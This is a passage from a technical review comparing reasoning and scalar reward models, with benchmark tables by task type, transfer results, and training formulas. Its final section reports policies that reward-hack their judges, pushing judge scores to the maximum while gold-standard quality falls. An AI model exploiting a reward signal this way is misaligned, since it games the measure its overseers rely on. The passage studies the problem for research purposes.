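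P(y | x) = sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

Ideally, training would maximize the logarithm of this sum, but nobody can add up every possible rationale. A standard mathematical result, Jensen's inequality, offers a way around the problem. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log P(y | x) ≥ average over z of log P(y | x, z).

The right-hand side is easy to estimate by sampling a few rationales, and raising it raises a lower bound on the left-hand side. Suppose the writer is equally likely to produce either of two rationales, and the scorer gives the true ranking a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left-hand side is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the right-hand side is (log 0.9 + log 0.1) / 2, or −1.20. The bound is stricter than the original goal because it heavily penalizes a badly misleading rationale, even if other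 rationales are good.

Yu and colleagues had derived Critic-RM's loss from a similar bound, but theirs also required the critiques to resemble those of an ideal critic. They used the filtered critiques in place of the ideal ones. The usual way to handle latent variables would be to train another language model to write rationales based on the true ranking. Lee and colleagues rejected this because it would take a lot of compute and was likely to produce spurious justifications for whatever label the model was given. Sampling from the critique-writing model itself avoids both the substitution and the extra model.

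At each training step, the writer produces eight rationales for an example. The scorer learns from each of them in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the true ranking. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

log P(y | x, z)

minus the average for the group. Suppose that, after four rationales about a pair of responses, the scorer gives the true ranking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20, with a mean of −0.51, so the advantages are 0.41, 0.29, 0 and −0.69. A reward for correct verdicts, the kind used to train most reasoning reward models, would treat the first three alike if they all led to the right choice. LatentRM's reward also favors rationales that leave the scorer more confident in the right answer.

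### Four reward models from one 4B base

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three alternatives, all trained on the same 43,201 examples from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The scalar model scores each response separately. The generative model writes both a rationale and scores, and is rewarded for ranking the responses correctly. The multitask model has a writer and a scorer, like LatentRM, but its writer is trained with the generative model's reward, which depends on the written scores and not on whether the rationale helps the scorer.

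In the table, rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. It is measured on held-out examples from the training sources. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Rank correlation | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
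| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

The two hybrids beat both pure designs on every measure in the table. They lead the generative model by about eight points on PPE Correctness, which strongly supports adding a scalar head to written reasoning. Their lead over the scalar model is harder to interpret. The hybrids receive all the responses together, while the scalar model receives one at a time, so some of the gain may come from comparing responses directly.

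The evidence that LatentRM's objective is better than multitask training is much weaker. The two differ by 0.006 in rank correlation, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Lee and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so differences this small could easily reverse in another run.

They also used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 100 steps of GRPO. A larger language model then compared the resulting policies' responses, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy, 52.0% against the multitask model's and 51.5% against the generative model's. It won 56.9% against the policy before any training, so training with the scalar model seems not to have helped and may have hurt. With about 1,000 comparisons per pair of policies, chance can move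 a win rate by one or two points, so the results do not show a clear difference between LatentRM and the other two reward models that reason. LatentRM's policy also wrote the shortest responses of the four trained policies, averaging 1,289 tokens, so longer responses do not explain its wins.

LatentRM's final scores can contradict its written ones. When the written scores favored the wrong response, the scorer often still ranked the responses correctly, and did so more often than the multitask model's scorer. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scorer draws on the analysis and doesn't simply copy the written scores. It also means that someone who relies on the rationale may misjudge which response scored higher.

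LatentRM's benchmark scores are high for a 4B model. They are close to those of the much larger J1-70B, although J1 started from an older model. They are well below those of Skywork-V2, an 8B scalar model trained on 26 million pairs. As with the earlier hybrids, LatentRM's main advantage over single-pass scoring may be that it needs far fewer labels.

The PPE Correctness average also hides large differences between subjects. Reinforcement learning lowered the generative model's average from 67.2 to 64.0, below the 65.8 of the scalar model, which writes no critique. The generative model still beat the scalar model on math, by 85.6 to 76.1, but lost on programming, by 50.0 to 59.5, and on following precise instructions, by 52.3 to 64.1. Adding a scalar head, as in LatentRM, raised the programming score to 61.6, but LatentRM scored only 55.4 on precise instructions, almost nine points below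 the scalar model. The scalar model was also the best of the four at ranking responses to safety prompts from the training sources, with a correlation of 0.929, compared with 0.850 for LatentRM.

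## Which tasks gain from reasoning before the verdict

The clearest way to measure what reasoning adds is to train two judges from the same model on the same data and let only one of them reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* does this by comparing RRM, which reasons before its verdict, with DirectJudge, which outputs only a verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, whose Reasoning section covers math and code, and agreement with human labels on PandaLM.

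| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| RRM, 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 72.9 |
| DirectJudge, 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| RRM, 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 |

At 32B, reasoning raised accuracy on math and code from 90.9% to 98.3%, eliminating about four-fifths of the errors. But it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on chat and 4.0 on hard chat, so the overall gain was only 0.8 points. At 7B, accuracy rose 10.5 points on math and code, fell 4.8 on safety, and rose 2.0 overall. The effects on chat, hard chat and safety reversed between the two sizes, so math and code are the only part of RewardBench that improved at both. The 7B judges were trained without the pairs built from questions with known answers, so the gain on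 math and code does not depend on that data. Reasoning also brought a small gain at both sizes on PandaLM, which covers qualities such as clarity and formality.

The chat section has only 358 pairs, so a drop of 1.4 points is about five verdicts. With voting over 16 rationales, RRM-32B's chat score returned to 96.1. Its hard chat score rose only to 81.4, so an occasional bad rationale does not explain the loss there. A judge that outputs only a verdict may learn from preference data what near-miss answers look like, as a scalar model does. The 27B Skywork scalar model scored 89.9 on hard chat. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that hard chat gained the most from reasoning when the judges were small Qwen3 models with no training as judges.

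### Switching a judge's reasoning on and off

Many recent language models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so researchers can test the same model as a judge both ways without any training. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five judges this way on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. They sorted the tasks into five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting or summarizing information), analysis (weighing evidence), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when reasoning is turned on.

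| Judge | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.0 | −1.8 | +4.4 | −0.8 | −3.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −3.1 | −2.5 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +5.2 | +1.7 |

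Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually helps. It helped four of the five judges, but the average overall gain was just 0.6 points. Knowledge was the only level at which all five improved. Scores changed most in writing, which has only 124 pairs.

A second experiment in the same study ranks the levels differently. Huang and colleagues trained a scalar judge and a generative judge on the same 39,000 legal pairs, first starting from Qwen3-8B and then from Qwen2.5-7B. The scalar judge was better on knowledge by almost four points with both starting models, although knowledge was where switching on reasoning had helped every judge in the first experiment. The generative judge was better on understanding with both, although switching on reasoning had helped least there. Together, the two experiments don't reliably show which legal tasks need reasoning. The starting model mattered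 more than the type of task. The generative judge scored 79.0 overall to the scalar judge's 73.0 when both were trained from Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason, but 70.8 to 72.6 when they were trained from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with reasoning switched on and off, using the general benchmarks JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning improved verdicts most on math and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and on some tests it made the verdicts worse.

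Three examples suggest how the effect of reasoning varies by task. One math problem depends on the number of factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Without long reasoning, the judge chose a solution that miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the other solution. In a pair of responses about why Mars looks red, one gave copper oxide as the cause instead of iron oxide, and the judge detected the error with and without long reasoning. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, reasoning made the judgment worse, because the judge reached a different answer from the better response and marked that response down.

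*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports JudgeBench results that fit this pattern only partly. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview beat GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, by 26 points on both coding and logic problems, 16 on knowledge and only 11 on math. JudgeBench's knowledge questions include college physics and chemistry, which often require calculation, so they don't test recall alone. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, and GPT-4o was judging its own errors.

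### Code, instructions and safety

The evidence that reasoning helps is less consistent for code than for math, although researchers often group the two. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of 4B models, the generative model beat the scalar one on math but lost to it on programming. *Themis* (2026) tested scalar, generative and reasoning reward models on code in several programming languages, without reference solutions, and the strongest were all scalar. Most reward models did poorly on code from real software projects, as opposed to programming contests. These models differ in training data as well as design, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

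Judges' training may be part of the problem. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a judge rewarded only for its verdict does not learn to recognize correct code reliably. Also rewarding the judge for rationales that agree with human reasoning brought large gains on code.

Precise instructions, such as a word limit, can also be checked, often by a program. Yet Lee and colleagues' generative model did worse than the scalar one on these too. A language model reads tokens instead of letters, which may make its written counts unreliable.

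*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on a wider range of instructions. The judges ranked several responses to each of 842 requests and were scored by the rank correlation between their order and the correct one. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people, and no dedicated reward model exceeded 0.2. Judges did better when they checked each requirement separately than when they compared whole responses. Their main weakness was missing violations, and style requirements were harder for them to verify than objective ones. The paper did not compare judges with and without reasoning, but its results suggest that a list of specific checks helps more than a general comparison.

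Results on safety are mixed. Reasoning lowered RRM's accuracy by 4.8 points at 7B and raised it by 1.2 points at 32B, and Lee and colleagues' scalar model ranked responses to safety prompts better than their reasoning models did. Many safety pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, and a judge can often identify the right one immediately. Extra reasoning may therefore mainly give a small judge more chances to reverse a correct verdict.

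More reasoning can also help with one part of a judgment and hurt another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer. With more reasoning, judges generally got better at telling which subgoal an agent was pursuing and whether it had succeeded, but two GPT-5.6 models got worse at telling whether the subgoal was feasible. Some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small budget cut their reasoning short.

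### Creative writing and research ideas

In the best test on creative writing, reasoning before the verdict made judges less accurate. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected pairs of short stories that people had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. It had to have a clear lead and to have been posted later, so it had had less time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues trained several judges on 43,827 pairs. The best scalar model agreed with the votes 78% of the time, and a generative model that wrote only "A" or "B" did almost as well. Generative models that learned to write rationales from GPT-4.1 reached only 72%. Judges with rationales became more accurate as model size increased, while verdict-only judges barely changed, so a larger judge might lose less accuracy by reasoning.

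*Beyond Correctness* (2025) offers mixed evidence that reasoning helps models judge creative writing. It tests them on 1,800 pairs of texts, in English or Chinese, which trained annotators scored for creativity and style. Its abstract reports 52.7% accuracy for scalar models and 81.8% for generative models that reason, but 81.8% is the English score of a single judge, the 7B version of RM-R1 built on an ordinary Qwen model. Two RM-R1 judges built on DeepSeek's reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the best scalar model scored 62.6%. General chatbots with reasoning did no better than those without it. The published English scores of two scalar models are also identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

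The most accurate judge in that comparison learned to write rubrics by imitating stronger models, while the two judges built on DeepSeek's models skipped that stage. Good rubrics may therefore explain its accuracy better than reasoning does.

Research ideas pose a similar difficulty, because the labels in *IdeaReward* come from peer reviews and citation counts. On pairs labeled from reviews, RRM-7B was right 51.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 58.0%. Two 8B scalar models trained on similar labels reached 67.3% and 67.8%. The 8B Skywork-V2 scalar model, which had no such training, scored only 50.4%, so the advantage came from training on relevant labels. The comparison includes no reasoning judge trained on the same pairs.

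### Why the gains differ

One explanation is that reasoning helps when the judge can solve the problem or check the solution, so the benefit depends on the judge as well as the subject. This fits math, where a judge that works out the answer doesn't have to rely on how convincing a solution looks. If the explanation is right, stronger reasoners should gain more, as Xiong and colleagues found with their judges of math steps. The two legal judges follow the same pattern. Code and precise instructions complicate the explanation, because a model that can only read and write may be unable to check work that a program could.

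Another explanation is that reasoning adds little when preferences depend on taste or the labels are noisy. Noise shrinks the measured gain even if reasoning helps. Suppose a label is right with probability q, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the label's errors. Then

measured accuracy = q × true accuracy + (1 − q) × (1 − true accuracy),

and so

measured gain = (2q − 1) × true gain.

If 70% of the labels are right, a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 4. This may explain some of the small effects on chat. But as long as more than half of the labels are right, this kind of noise cannot turn a gain into a loss, so it does not explain the six-point drop on Reddit stories.

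That drop may occur because readers respond to qualities that are hard to put into words. Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories often had a surprising twist or joke, while losing ones felt dry. The training method is an equally plausible cause. Their judge learned to imitate a stronger model's rationales, and Chiang and colleagues found that this can make a judge less accurate than training it without rationales. A fairer test would use reinforcement learning to train a judge of stories to reason.

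Subjective tasks can also gain from reasoning. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested language models on sentiment analysis. Turning on reasoning improved the labeling of a wide range of emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but it made results worse in 36 to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. People disagree about emotions, so the number of distinctions a task requires may matter more than whether it has an objective answer.

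### When the "direct" answer contains reasoning

The results of many of these comparisons depend on whether the model still reasons when it is supposed to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning in writing and answering directly. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. The "direct" score then already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so the measured gain is too small.

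Ariel and colleagues compared written reasoning with direct answers obtained in two ways. They either requested the answer, by prompting the model to give only its final answer, or forced it, by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens. They ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH problems, reasoning in writing raised its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers.

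The difference arose because 79% of the model's requested answers ran past 16 tokens. If long answers are about as accurate as answers with full reasoning, and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured. Forced answers have a flaw of their own, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers.

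Studies of judges have the same weakness as Ariel and colleagues' study of models that answer questions. When Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off, their prompts still asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so their experiments compare long reasoning with short reasoning. For some models, *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) compares medium reasoning effort with low effort. If a judge nearly always explains itself, w is close to 1, and the formula predicts almost no gain however much the judge needs to reason. This makes the small gains on legal tasks hard to interpret. DirectJudge and the verdict-only judge of stories avoid the problem because they were trained to output only a verdict.

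On/off tests probably also understate the gain by different amounts for different tasks. Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote long answers to 43% of math questions and 32% of logic and language questions, and did so more often for harder math questions. If judges behave the same way, the tests understate the gain most in math, where the measured gain is already largest.

### The evidence by type of task

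| Type of task | Effect of reasoning first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Large gain, especially for judges that reason well | Strong: judges trained on the same data, and on/off tests |
| Code | Large gain for strong reasoners, possible loss for small ones | Moderate: tests disagree, and the best control combines code with math |
| Factual and academic knowledge | Small or mixed, larger when questions need calculation | Moderate: on/off tests, but judges still explained briefly with reasoning off |
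| Legal tasks | Gain of about half a point | Weak: brief explanations with reasoning off, and inconsistent results by level |
| General chat | Close to zero | Moderate: same-data control, but the direction changes with model size |
| Safety | Mixed, with a loss for a 7B judge | Moderate: same-data controls, but the direction changes with model size |
| Precise instructions | Possible loss | Weak: one comparison of 4B models |
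| Computer-use agents | Gain on most measures, loss on judging feasibility | Weak: one benchmark |
| Creative writing | Loss in the only same-data test | Weak: one training method, and a conflicting result from one judge |
| Research ideas | Unknown | None: no comparison isolates reasoning |

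## Whether reasoning transfers better to unfamiliar data

Advocates of reasoning reward models often claim that scalar models match or beat them on data like the training set but lose elsewhere. Testing this requires measuring accuracy on both held-out examples from the training sources and out-of-distribution examples. Lee and colleagues' 4B models only partly fit the claim. The scalar model did better than the generative one on familiar data and worse on RM-Bench, but slightly better on PPE Correctness.

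Data can be unfamiliar in several ways. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) separates new questions from new responses. All of its fine-tuned judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training. Most also had trouble with responses from newer language models, while responses from older ones caused little difficulty. A verifier trained on grade-school problems that then judges competition problems faces harder questions in a familiar subject. As a policy trains, its responses drift away from the reward model's data. Most of the studies below switch to a different benchmark, which changes the questions, the responses and the labeling standard at once.

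### Learning from right and wrong judgments

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, made the claim prominent. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to learn to judge without rationales from people or from a stronger model, so they adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model learns from its own reasoning:

1. The model reads a question and two responses, writes a rationale, and picks a response.
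2. A program checks the pick against the preference label and sorts the judgments into right and wrong.
3. The model trains on the sorted judgments.
4. The updated model judges a fresh third of the dataset, for three rounds in all.

The simpler version, STaR-SFT, imitates the right judgments and discards the rest. STaR-DPO also learns from the wrong ones. It pairs a right judgment with a wrong judgment of the same two responses and minimizes

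loss = −log(a / (a + b)),

where a is the right judgment's current probability divided by its probability before training, and b is the same ratio for the wrong judgment. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the right judgment becomes twice as probable and the wrong one half as probable, the loss falls to −log(2 / 2.5), or 0.22.

Mahan and colleagues trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback, which contains 61,000 pairs of responses to general requests, and another on UltraInteract, which covers math, code and logic. Each set included a Bradley-Terry scalar model and a generative judge that outputs only a verdict. The judges that write rationales decided by majority vote over 32 rationales. In the table, the first two columns of scores are for judges trained on UltraFeedback, and the last three are for those trained on UltraInteract.

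| Judge | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, Reasoning | RewardBench, other sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationales | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Scalar | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 | – |
| Verdict only | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 | – |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

These results fit the claim well. The trained judges tied on UltraFeedback, the scalar model led by about four points on UltraInteract, and STaR-DPO did best on RewardBench as a whole. Most strikingly, the scalar model trained on math and code did worse than guessing on RewardBench's math and code. It had probably learned a cue that favored wrong answers there, perhaps because correct UltraInteract solutions are closer in style to RewardBench's faulty solutions than to its reference answers.

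In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred the longer list for its detail. The judge trained with STaR-DPO chose the shorter response, reasoning that the user had asked for two species.

Learning from wrong judgments seems to matter a lot. STaR-SFT scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on creative writing. STaR raised accuracy there only from 60.0% to 60.7%, while GRPO reached 83.2%.

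### Longer rationales

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Think-RM* whether the length of reasoning matters. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write ten long judgments of each pair in HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences. For each pair, they kept the longest judgment that reached the right verdict. They dropped pairs with no correct judgment, which left 6,000 pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the kept judgments, then trained it further with GRPO. The other trained judges in the table started from the same model and used the same pairs. HelpSteer3 has similar sources to HelpSteer2, but its examples are more varied and difficult.

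| Judge | HelpSteer2, held out | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Tokens per RM-Bench judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5 | 65.3 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 344 |
| Scalar | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 | – |
| Short rationales, learned from people | 81.0 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 102 |
| Short rationales, learned from QwQ, 16 votes | 77.6 | 72.2 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

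Think-RM beat the scalar model by six points on familiar data, which contradicts the first half of the claim. The scalar model trained on only six thousand pairs, and the usual strength of scalar models on familiar data probably depends on having more examples. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned also beat verdict-only judges on familiar data at every model size. Those judges learned to judge creative writing through GRPO, whereas the judges of Reddit stories lost accuracy by imitating GPT-4.1's rationales. However, another generative reward model supplied the labels, so the result may not hold for readers' preferences.

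Think-RM's lead over the scalar model also doesn't grow steadily as the data becomes less familiar. It shrinks from 6.0 points on HelpSteer2 to 1.4 on HelpSteer3, then rises to 8.3 on RewardBench and 6.8 on RM-Bench. Within RM-Bench, the lead is 12.8 points on math and 0.8 on code. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as unfamiliarity, so on a math-heavy benchmark, a gain from reasoning can be mistaken for better transfer.

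### More data

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *GRAM-R²*. They first trained a 14B Qwen3 model on 40,500 preferences with human explanations, to explain why a given response had won. This explainer wrote rationales for a million labeled pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to judge from them. In three further rounds, the judge labeled 500,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the explainer wrote rationales for its labels. They then trained the judge on the human explanations.

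The explainer wrote four rationales for each pair. To avoid generic praise, Wang and colleagues kept the one that was likely given the pair and its label but unlikely without them.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, labeled pairs only | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| Verdict only, labeled pairs only | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R², one rationale | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| GRAM-R², 16 votes | 86.1 | 81.6 |

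The paper's introduction reports RM-Bench gains of 10.1 points over the scalar model and 6.9 over the verdict-only judge, both with 16 votes. With one rationale, the gains are 9.7 and 6.5. Neither baseline was trained on the Stack Exchange pairs. A closer control, trained on labeled and self-labeled pairs without rationales, scored 80.4, so the rationales account for about 5.3 points.

This is weaker evidence about transfer than about accuracy. The million training pairs already cover chat, code and safety, so RM-Bench is more familiar to these judges than RewardBench's chat prompts are to a judge trained on UltraInteract. Wang and colleagues also compared the scalar model with the others only on outside benchmarks, so their results don't show whether rationales help more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

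### When training makes transfer worse

Writing a rationale does not guarantee good transfer. In another experiment, Mahan and colleagues told a model which response had won, asked it to explain why, and trained a judge to imitate the explanations. The table compares this judge with STaR-DPO, both using 32 votes, after each round of training on UltraInteract.

| Round | Imitated explanations: UltraInteract | Imitated explanations: RewardBench | STaR-DPO: UltraInteract | STaR-DPO: RewardBench |
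|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 68.6 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 88.4 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 58.2 | 90.2 | 79.2 |

The two judges were almost equally accurate on familiar data but scored 21 points apart on RewardBench. The judge that imitated explanations got worse at unfamiliar tasks as it improved on familiar ones, and it finished almost 20 points below the untrained model's 77.8. The same method also scored below the untrained model when the training data was UltraFeedback, reaching 69.5 on RewardBench.

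Mahan and colleagues suspect that the training rationales were too unlike what the judge would write itself, so on new tasks it may write rationales of a kind it never learned to judge from. Their other results support this only partly. A judge that started with GPT-4's rationales rose from 69.6 to 78.3 on RewardBench after two rounds of training on its own. But a judge that started with rationales from Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.1 to 63.4 after two rounds on its own, the opposite of what we would expect if they were right.

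GRAM-R² was also trained on explanations written by a model that knew which response was preferred, and it did well on outside benchmarks. The variety of the training pairs and the quality of the explanations may be two reasons. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, a judge trained on explanations from the trained 14B explainer scored 74.3 on RM-Bench, while one trained on explanations from a prompted GPT-4o scored 64.7.

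Milder losses occur even with better methods. STaR-DPO lost three points on the non-reasoning sections of RewardBench after training on UltraInteract. Lee and colleagues' generative model scored below its untrained base on PPE Correctness after reinforcement learning.

### Varied preferences and subjects

Scalar models can also do well on unfamiliar kinds of preference. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one of them fit. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits someone who wants a legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best model was an 8B Skywork-V2 scalar model, which picked the fitting response in 70.0% of pairs. But most of the generative judges were prompted chatbots rather than trained reasoning models, so the ranking gives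 little evidence of what training a judge to reason would achieve.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares four reward model designs across 14 subjects. A generative judge of whole solutions was the most robust and brought gains in every subject. A generative judge of individual steps was not competitive. Much of the evidence in favor of judging steps comes from math.

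### Other explanations for better transfer

A generative judge may transfer well because its base model could already judge. Testing the judge before training helps check this. In the UltraInteract experiment, the untrained judge beat the scalar model by more than 26 points on RewardBench's Reasoning section, and STaR-DPO's training added another 10.6. So most of the advantage over the scalar model existed before training. But the untrained judge needed to reason to use that ability. It scored 60.6 on RewardBench without a rationale, and 75.2 or 77.8 with one (the paper gives both figures). Prior ability explains less in Hong and colleagues' experiment, where the untrained judge scored below the scalar model on all four test sets.

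Comparisons between judges with different base models cannot show whether reasoning transfers better to unfamiliar data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its scalar model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but its attempt to train a generative judge from the same model failed, and it succeeded only with a model that had already learned to reason. *Think Twice* (2025) contrasts the high RewardBench score of INF-ORM, a scalar model, with its weaker result on RM-Bench, where reasoning judges do better. Those judges also differ from INF-ORM in base model and training data.

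Some of the gain from reasoning judges may come from seeing both responses, since most of them compare two responses while scalar models usually score each one alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the scalar model with a verdict-only judge, which sees both responses but writes no reasoning, added 3.2 points on RM-Bench, about a third of GRAM-R²'s total gain. But the verdict-only judge trained on UltraInteract still transferred poorly, and Hong and colleagues' judges, which saw both responses and wrote short rationales, only matched the scalar model on RM-Bench. Lee and colleagues' comparison has no verdict-only judge, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing both responses from the effect of reasoning.

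The judging format can matter a lot even without training. In Zhou and Li's tests, the same Qwen2.5-7B model scored 66.8% as a verifier, 58.2% when it ranked the responses together, and 43.8% when it rated them one at a time, probably because ties counted as errors.

When STaR-DPO was trained on UltraFeedback, its lead on RewardBench depended on voting. With a single rationale, it scored 78.5 after the second round and 79.2 after the third, about the same as the verdict-only judge's 78.9. Think-RM provides the best test of whether more computation alone is enough. Sixteen short rationales used 3.5 times as many tokens as one Think-RM judgment but scored 6.5 points lower on RM-Bench, so how a judge uses its tokens matters. Neither study gave the scalar model a matching computing budget, for example by making it larger.

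Think-RM and GRAM-R² learned from rationales written by larger teacher models, while the scalar models they beat learned only from labels. Some of their advantage may therefore be knowledge passed on by the teachers. Hong and colleagues' judge, trained on short rationales from the same teacher, QwQ, gained almost nothing on RM-Bench. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a long rationale can pass on more than a short one.

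STaR-DPO, trained on UltraInteract without a teacher model, scored 87.2 on RewardBench's Reasoning section. A verdict-only judge that used the same base model and training pairs, and also saw both responses, scored 70.8. Voting added 4.8 points across RewardBench as a whole, so it probably explains less than half of the 16.4-point difference on Reasoning.

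## What happens when a policy is trained against a reasoning judge

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones, some of which the judge may overrate. Suppose a judge badly overrates one response in 10,000. This would hardly affect its score on a benchmark with 2,000 prompts. But a policy that writes 8,000 responses per training step would probably produce an overrated one within a few steps, and GRPO would then make such responses more frequent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare the process to picking the highest of many random numbers using noisy feedback. When there are more numbers, the feedback tends to overrate the winner by more.

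### A large model as the gold standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the gold standard, because people can't rate every response that a policy writes over a long training run. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. They then trained policies against these small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold standard's fall, the policy is exploiting errors that the gold standard does not share.

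The non-reasoning judges learned to write only the score. They resemble scalar models in this respect, but they kept their ordinary output layer, and the study did not test a scalar head. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and then practiced with GRPO. Their reward for a readable score was

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold standard's score)² / 81.

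A judge that wrote 5 when the gold-standard score was 8 received a reward of 1 − 9/81 ≈ 0.89. The GRPO stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly, cutting the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The policies were the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each was trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. A reasoning judge used as much hardware as the policy.

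### Which judges led to high gold-standard scores

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and none prevented it either.

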